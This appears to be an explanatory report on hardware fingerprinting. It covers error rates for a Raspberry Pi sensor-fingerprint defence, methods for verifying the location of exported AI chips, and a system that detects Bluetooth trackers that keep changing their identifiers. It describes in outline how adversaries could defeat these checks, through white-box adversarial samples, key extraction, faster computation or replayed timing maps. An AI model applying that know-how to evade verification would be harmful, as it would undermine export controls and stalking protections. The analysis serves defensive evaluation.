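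| Samples | Impostor accepted, one attempt | Impostor accepted, 100 attempts | Genuine board rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 independent results | 0.11% | 10.6% | 6.5% |
| Five blocks of four | 4.4% | 98.9% | 25.1% |
| All 20 identical | 18% | Almost certain | 36% |

Correlation within an attempt therefore makes both errors more common. The 100-attempt column also assumes that separate attempts are independent. If one board always fails and another always succeeds, repeating the attempt changes neither result, and the average success rate is wrong for both boards.

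Raising the requirement to 12 matches out of 20 would cut the impostor's chance of passing at least once in 100 attempts to about 0.3%, assuming independence, but the weak genuine board would fail 27% of the time. Taking 40 samples and still requiring half to match would reduce both error rates, to about four in a million per attempt for the impostor and 2.4% for the weak genuine board. More samples help less if they come from the same few hours.

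The 2023 detectors could use a separate threshold for each board, which the researchers suggest setting 0.1 below the board's measured true positive rate. A board with a 74% rate would then need 13 matches out of 20 samples to pass. Even if the samples were independent, it would fail about 12% of the time, so the operator would probably want more samples or a second check before blocking it.

### Limits on attempts

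If the system allowed at most ten attempts, the impostor in the independent case would have a 1.1% chance of getting in. Such a limit would probably also have stopped the attacks by Garcia and colleagues, which succeeded only after 30 to 80 failures. The Raspberry Pi system's slow measurements could also limit attempts. Measuring twenty groups of ten vectors takes about seven hours and 40 minutes, so 100 attempts would take a month if the server enforced that pace.

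A strict lockout gives attackers a new way to disrupt the system, since they could fail on purpose under a genuine sensor's name. Slowing further attempts and alerting staff would be safer than blocking the sensor automatically.

Applying these calculations to the 18% success rate has a more basic problem, because that figure comes from a white-box experiment. An attacker with a copy of the classifier can test each altered sample on it and submit only those that work. At an 18% success rate, collecting 20 such samples would take about 111 tries on average, none of them visible to the operator, and the system would then accept the device on the first attempt. For this attacker, the drop from 88% to 18% means only some extra computing, unless a fresh challenge makes the prepared samples useless. Repeated sampling and limits on attempts are much more useful against an attacker who has only a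 surrogate and can't be sure which samples will pass.

### What a credible test reports

Carlini and colleagues recommend combining attacks sample by sample, counting a sample as vulnerable if any attack succeeds on it. For the combined Raspberry Pi defence, the published figures are consistent with anywhere from 17.8% to 97% of samples being vulnerable, depending on how often the eight attacks succeed on the same samples. The share is probably near the lower end, because the most successful single attack often comes close to the combined result.

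Results also need enough detail for an operator to compare the test with a real deployment. The table applies this to the Raspberry Pi defence test.

| What to report | Raspberry Pi defence test |
|---|---|
| Access assumed, including knowledge of the defence | Full knowledge of the classifier, but attacks not adapted to the defence |
| Route of delivery | Altered values fed directly to the classifier |
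| Number of devices | 45 boards of four models, with one target per model |
| Time since enrolment | Not given for the attacks |
| Worst device | About 0.80 for genuine boards; only averages for attacking boards |
| Attempts allowed | No limit considered |

Researchers who report the number of devices should also report how many are the same model. "Worst device" refers to two boards, the genuine one that the system rejects most often and the impostor that it accepts most often. For any system that can reject samples, Carlini and colleagues also suggest plotting accuracy on genuine inputs against the threshold, which lets an operator choose a different threshold from the researchers'.

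Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues have published their code, data and trained models, so other researchers could fill most of these gaps without buying boards. They could start by retuning the attacks on the defended classifier, reporting the results for each board, and counting only timings that a Raspberry Pi could plausibly produce.

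## What changes when the device's owner is the attacker?

In the factory example, the owner of the sensors wants the gateway to recognise them. Other systems have to identify a device even when its owner doesn't want them to. For example, a government may want to check that an exported AI chip is still in the approved country, while the company that bought it may want to hide it, substitute another chip or move it across a border.

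An owner already has most of what other attackers have to steal. The owner can measure the genuine device at any time, study it for years, and control its software, cooling and power supply. Restricted access, protected measuring software and isolation are much weaker defences against an owner, because they depend on whoever runs the device being on the verifier's side. A limit on attempts still restricts how often the owner can submit measurements to the verifier, but not how often the owner can practise in private.

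An owner who only wants a device to go unrecognised can unplug it. Moving it secretly is harder, because something at the approved location has to keep responding as if it were the device.

### Location rules for AI chips

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing in early December 2026 that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that on 8 December negotiators released a text of the annual defence bill that includes the act. Both chambers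 of Congress still had to vote on the bill.

In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Laiba Rehman (2026) quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. That version would let the department choose among software, firmware, hardware and physical mechanisms, including periodic inspections. A hardware fingerprint could qualify, but the definition doesn't require one. The department would have a year to impose the requirement. It would also have to make companies report evidence of tampering, including attempts to spoof a mechanism. Rehman objects that "periodic" doesn't mean unannounced, and an owner who knows the date of an inspection can move things beforehand. Electronic checks have to be unpredictable for the same reason.

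The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether tracking is feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, though never in writing, that the company could implement the mandates, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

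Faisal reports that Nvidia will now require companies outside the US that rent out AI computing to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for government audits. When Nvidia first described its monitoring service, it told Tom's Hardware that customers would install the software themselves. A smuggler has no reason to install it, but the software can help honest customers show where their chips are, and a chip that never reports may deserve a closer look.

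### Measuring distance with a key inside the chip

A server can limit how far away a chip is by timing its answer to a message. If the round trip takes time t and signals travel at speed v, the distance d satisfies

d ≤ ½ v t

In optical fibre, the signal speed v is about 200,000 kilometres per second, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows a distance of at most 100 kilometres. Using several servers in known places can narrow down the chip's location. The owner can add delay but can't make the signal travel faster, so a quick answer is good evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow answer is only weak evidence that it is far away.

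A location check finds whatever device sends the answer, which could be a decoy. The usual way to prove that the right chip answered is attestation, in which the chip signs a report with a secret key. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together how this works on Nvidia's H100 from experiments, patents and driver code, because Nvidia publishes few details. The factory burns a unique key into each chip. At start-up, the chip combines this key with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key, which it uses to sign the report. A verifier follows a chain of five certificates back to Nvidia, checks that Nvidia hasn't revoked any of them, and compares the firmware measurements with the expected values.

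The system protects a customer's data from the company that runs the computer, so its threat model already includes a hostile operator. This attacker can replace firmware, intercept traffic and remove the graphics card. But the model excludes opening the chip's package to probe the circuits, which Gu and colleagues consider difficult and likely to destroy the chip. It also excludes loss of availability, since an operator can always switch the machine off.

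*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* treats the first exclusion as the weak point. It warns that an owner with laboratory equipment could perhaps extract the key and put it in a decoy, though it doesn't report that anyone has done this to an Nvidia chip.

The risk of destroying the chip while extracting its key limits what the owner can gain, because a key from a dead chip only lets the owner pretend that the chip still works. To move a thousand chips secretly, an owner would need to extract a thousand keys without destroying the chips. A firmware flaw that exposed the keys of every chip of one model would be much more useful to a smuggler.

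### Enrolling chips before sale

*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, published in May 2026, proposes replacing the key with a hardware fingerprint. Before a chip is sold, the verifier runs a measuring program on it with many random numbers, called seeds, and records the results. Later, trusted servers send the chip one of these seeds as a fresh challenge. The answer must match the recorded fingerprint and arrive within the expected time.

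The program makes the chip's processing blocks race to read and increase a shared counter. The order in which they reach it differs slightly between chips. The seed determines which threads take part and how long each waits, so a new seed produces a new fingerprint.

On the 24 H200 chips mentioned earlier, the researchers made ten runs with each of two seeds. They used eight runs for enrolment and matched each of the other two to the most similar enrolled run. This identified the right chip 98.8% of the time. Using the better match from a pair of runs raised accuracy to 100%, with a 95% confidence interval starting at 98.5%. In a separate test on eight chips, 16 seeds gave clearly different fingerprints.

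That interval is what 240 independent pairs would produce, but the pairs came from only 24 chips, so the uncertainty about other chips is greater. The test also measured identification in a closed set, whereas a location check needs verification. The paper sets no acceptance threshold and doesn't report how often a wrong chip would pass. Accepting the better of two answers would give a substitute two chances to pass.

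The scheme is secure only if an attacker can't produce the right answer in time without the chip. This has to hold even when the attacker owns the device and has the measuring program, but the paper doesn't rule out two ways of breaking it.

The owner might learn to predict the chip's answers. At 2.9 seconds a run, an owner could collect nearly 30,000 answers a day from one chip. No one knows whether any number of answers would be enough to predict the answer to a new seed. The researchers expect finding out to take several rounds of attack and redesign, preferably with Nvidia's knowledge of the hardware.

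The owner might also get the answer faster, by improving the program or running the chip above its normal speed, and use the time saved to hide a longer journey. The server measures

t = 2d / v + c

where c is the computing time. If c varies by 1%, or 29 milliseconds, the distance is uncertain by 2,900 kilometres. A 7% speed-up would in principle hide a move to anywhere on Earth. To locate a chip to within 500 kilometres, the server would have to know the computing time to within about 0.17%. The paper identifies this problem but reports no measurements of response time or distance, so the experiment tested only the identification half of the proposal.

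A shorter program would help, though it might be less accurate. The researchers also suggest developing many different fingerprinting programs and keeping some secret, so an owner can't prepare for all of them. But the verifier has to enrol each chip with every program before the sale, while it still controls the chip.

The supply of seeds has the same limit. One check a day for five years needs about 1,830 seeds. With eight enrolment runs per seed, as in the experiment, measuring them would take almost 12 hours per chip. Anyone who obtained these records could answer the challenges without the chip, so the verifier would have to keep them secret for years. In *Hardware-Rooted PUF Fingerprinting for Device-Level Traceability in Knowledge Distillation*, which describes a system for tracing a leaked AI model to the device it came from, Lyu, Liu and colleagues (2026) similarly assume that the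 attacker never gets access to the enrolment database.

The fingerprint's stability is also untested. Every chip is shipped and restarted between enrolment and its first check, and a restart alone made the older browser-based graphics fingerprint much less accurate. If honest owners' chips sometimes failed the check for this reason, an owner who had moved a chip could blame its failure on the same fault.

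### Two Blackwell chips under heavy load

In June 2026, Alpay and Alpay tested whether heavy use disturbs the timing map that their method uses as a graphics chip's fingerprint. In their threat model, a customer rents a chip and doesn't trust the company operating the computer. That company might substitute a different chip, move the customer's job, lie about the location or replay evidence from another machine.

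The researchers ran an RTX 5090, a card from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, at full load for six hours and recorded 358 maps. The lowest correlation with the first map was about 0.9998, although one table in the paper gives 0.9997. A block's average waiting time typically varied by 0.09 clock cycles. The map of a second Blackwell card, an RTX PRO 6000, also kept a correlation of at least 0.9998 while they changed how much memory was in use.

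This is good evidence that load doesn't disturb the map during a run, but it doesn't show that the map can tell two cards of the same model apart, because the cards tested were different products. One has 170 active processing blocks and the other 188, so a verifier could distinguish them by counting blocks. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge this and rely on earlier research for cards of the same model. To judge the 0.9998, we'd need to know how closely the maps of two RTX 5090s resemble each other. If their correlation were 0.9999, the difference between cards would be smaller than the variation within one.

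A stable map is also a disadvantage when the operator is the attacker, because the operator can record it and submit it again. The paper describes no challenge that would change the map.

Alpay and Alpay tested location separately, by measuring network delays. Using 168 measuring stations on the public internet, they placed a computer with a third Blackwell chip, a B200, within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations. The nearest station got a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, so the computer could be at most 79 kilometres from that station. An older V100 had no station so close, and the measurements placed it only within 270 kilometres of its declared site.

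These distances are much tighter than a 2.9-second fingerprint could give, because an ordinary network reply needs almost no computation. But the reply comes from the computer's network connection, not from the graphics chip. Alpay and Alpay argue that the fingerprint rules out a relay, but a certificate containing both results doesn't prove that the computer that replied contains the chip that produced the map. The May proposal avoids this gap by timing the fingerprint itself, but it is less precise. Neither paper tests a method that both limits distance tightly and firmly links the result to the chip.

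### What each method assumes about the owner

| Method | What the owner must be unable to do | Link between chip and location |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation with a built-in key | Extract the key, or misuse it through a firmware flaw | Strong if the server times the signed answer |
| Fingerprint with fresh challenges | Predict answers, compute them faster than expected, or obtain the enrolment records | Strong, but computing time blurs the distance |
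| Timing map with network delays | Submit a recorded map, or keep the chip away from the computer that answers | Weak, because the two measurements are separate |

Attestation is the strongest of the three where the chip supports it. It gives an exact answer, already works on data-centre chips and lets Nvidia revoke a key. Alpay and Alpay rank it above their own method, which they intend for cards without attestation. Nvidia's location software combines attestation features with time delays, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. A fingerprint might still be worth adding, because an owner who had extracted a key would then also have to imitate the chip.

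None of these methods can make an owner respond to a check. A chip that doesn't respond may be in another country, but it may also be broken, in storage or behind a firewall. The rules therefore have to specify what happens after a missed check. A realistic aim, which the policy researcher Tim Fist described to Reuters, is to sort chips into those that smugglers very probably don't have and those that need investigation. For this, a check doesn't have to catch every smuggler, but legitimately held chips have to pass it reliably, or inspectors will have too many cases.

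### Bluetooth trackers that change their names

A Bluetooth tracker helps its owner find lost keys, but a stalker can hide one in somebody else's bag. Phones warn people about unknown trackers that travel with them, mostly by detecting the same identifier repeatedly. A stalker can defeat this with a modified tracker that changes its identifier with every transmission.

*AirCatch* (Mishra, Noubir and colleagues, 2026) looks for the radio that sends the identifiers. Its receiver, which costs about $10, measures the error in a transmitter's carrier frequency, both overall and separately for each of the four possible transitions between bits (0 to 0, 0 to 1, 1 to 0 and 1 to 1). The separate measurements help to distinguish transmitters with similar average errors. The tracker isn't enrolled beforehand, because the person carrying the receiver has never seen it before. The system only has to detect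 that many short-lived identifiers come from one radio.

It divides the recording into short observations, each covering one identifier for up to two minutes, and groups those with similar frequency errors. For each group, it calculates roughly

D = (M / n) / r

where M is the number of different identifiers, n is the number of observations and r is the radius of the group's dense core. An ordinary tag keeps its identifier through several observations, which makes M / n small. Unrelated devices have different frequency errors, which makes r large. A tracker that keeps changing its identifier has a high M / n and a small r, so the stalker's own evasion raises the score. The system raises an alarm if D exceeds 1.15 and the evidence spans at least 40 minutes.

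Mishra and colleagues tested this on three recorded commutes, with trackers transmitting every 2 to 60 seconds. The system detected the tracker in every setting and gave no false alarms when no tracker was present, including during almost three hours at an airport. But the threshold of 1.15 suited these recordings. A threshold of 1.0 caused a false alarm at the airport, and at 1.3 the system missed some evidence of the tracker in the car. Because the threshold worked only within this narrow range, perfect results are less likely on new journeys.

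The threat model gives the stalker full control of the tracker's firmware and knowledge of the detection method, but the tests varied only the identifiers and the timing of transmissions. A tracker that deliberately changed its carrier frequency would spread its observations over a larger radius and could lower D below the threshold. Mishra and colleagues leave this to future work, arguing that it requires low-level control of the radio, which many commercial tags don't offer, and that large changes would cause receivers to miss messages. Both points are reasonable, but the study didn't measure how much a tracker could vary its frequency before it stopped being useful to the stalker.

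### The same disguise protects privacy

Phones and headphones also change their Bluetooth addresses so that shops or strangers can't follow the people who carry them. A radio fingerprint undoes this protection. Mishra and colleagues cite earlier research that tracked devices this way, and hardware countermeasures that hide the carrier error to prevent such tracking. Concealing a radio's identity, as Lu and colleagues did with 4G radios, also helps protect owners from being tracked.

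Whether the owner counts as the attacker therefore depends on what the device is used for. If chip makers built the disguise into ordinary Bluetooth chips, it would protect people with headphones but also hide stalkers' trackers that use the same chips. Without it, a $10 receiver can help a victim find a tracker, but similar equipment could help a stalker follow the victim's phone. Mishra and colleagues limited this risk in their study by discarding the raw signals and destroying the keys that could have linked identifiers across recordings, but someone else with the same receiver wouldn't have to take these precautions.

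Owners of AI chips also have a privacy interest, even if they have smuggled nothing. According to The Decoder, China's cybersecurity agency has questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in its products, and Nvidia denies that there are any. CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the Chip Security Act, replies that a location check would confirm only a chip's approximate region, while operators already record each chip's power use and temperature. That comparison is fair if the check reports only a region, but the measurements that placed the B200 within 44 kilometres reveal far more than is needed to enforce a rule about countries, so the rule should also limit what the verifier may record.
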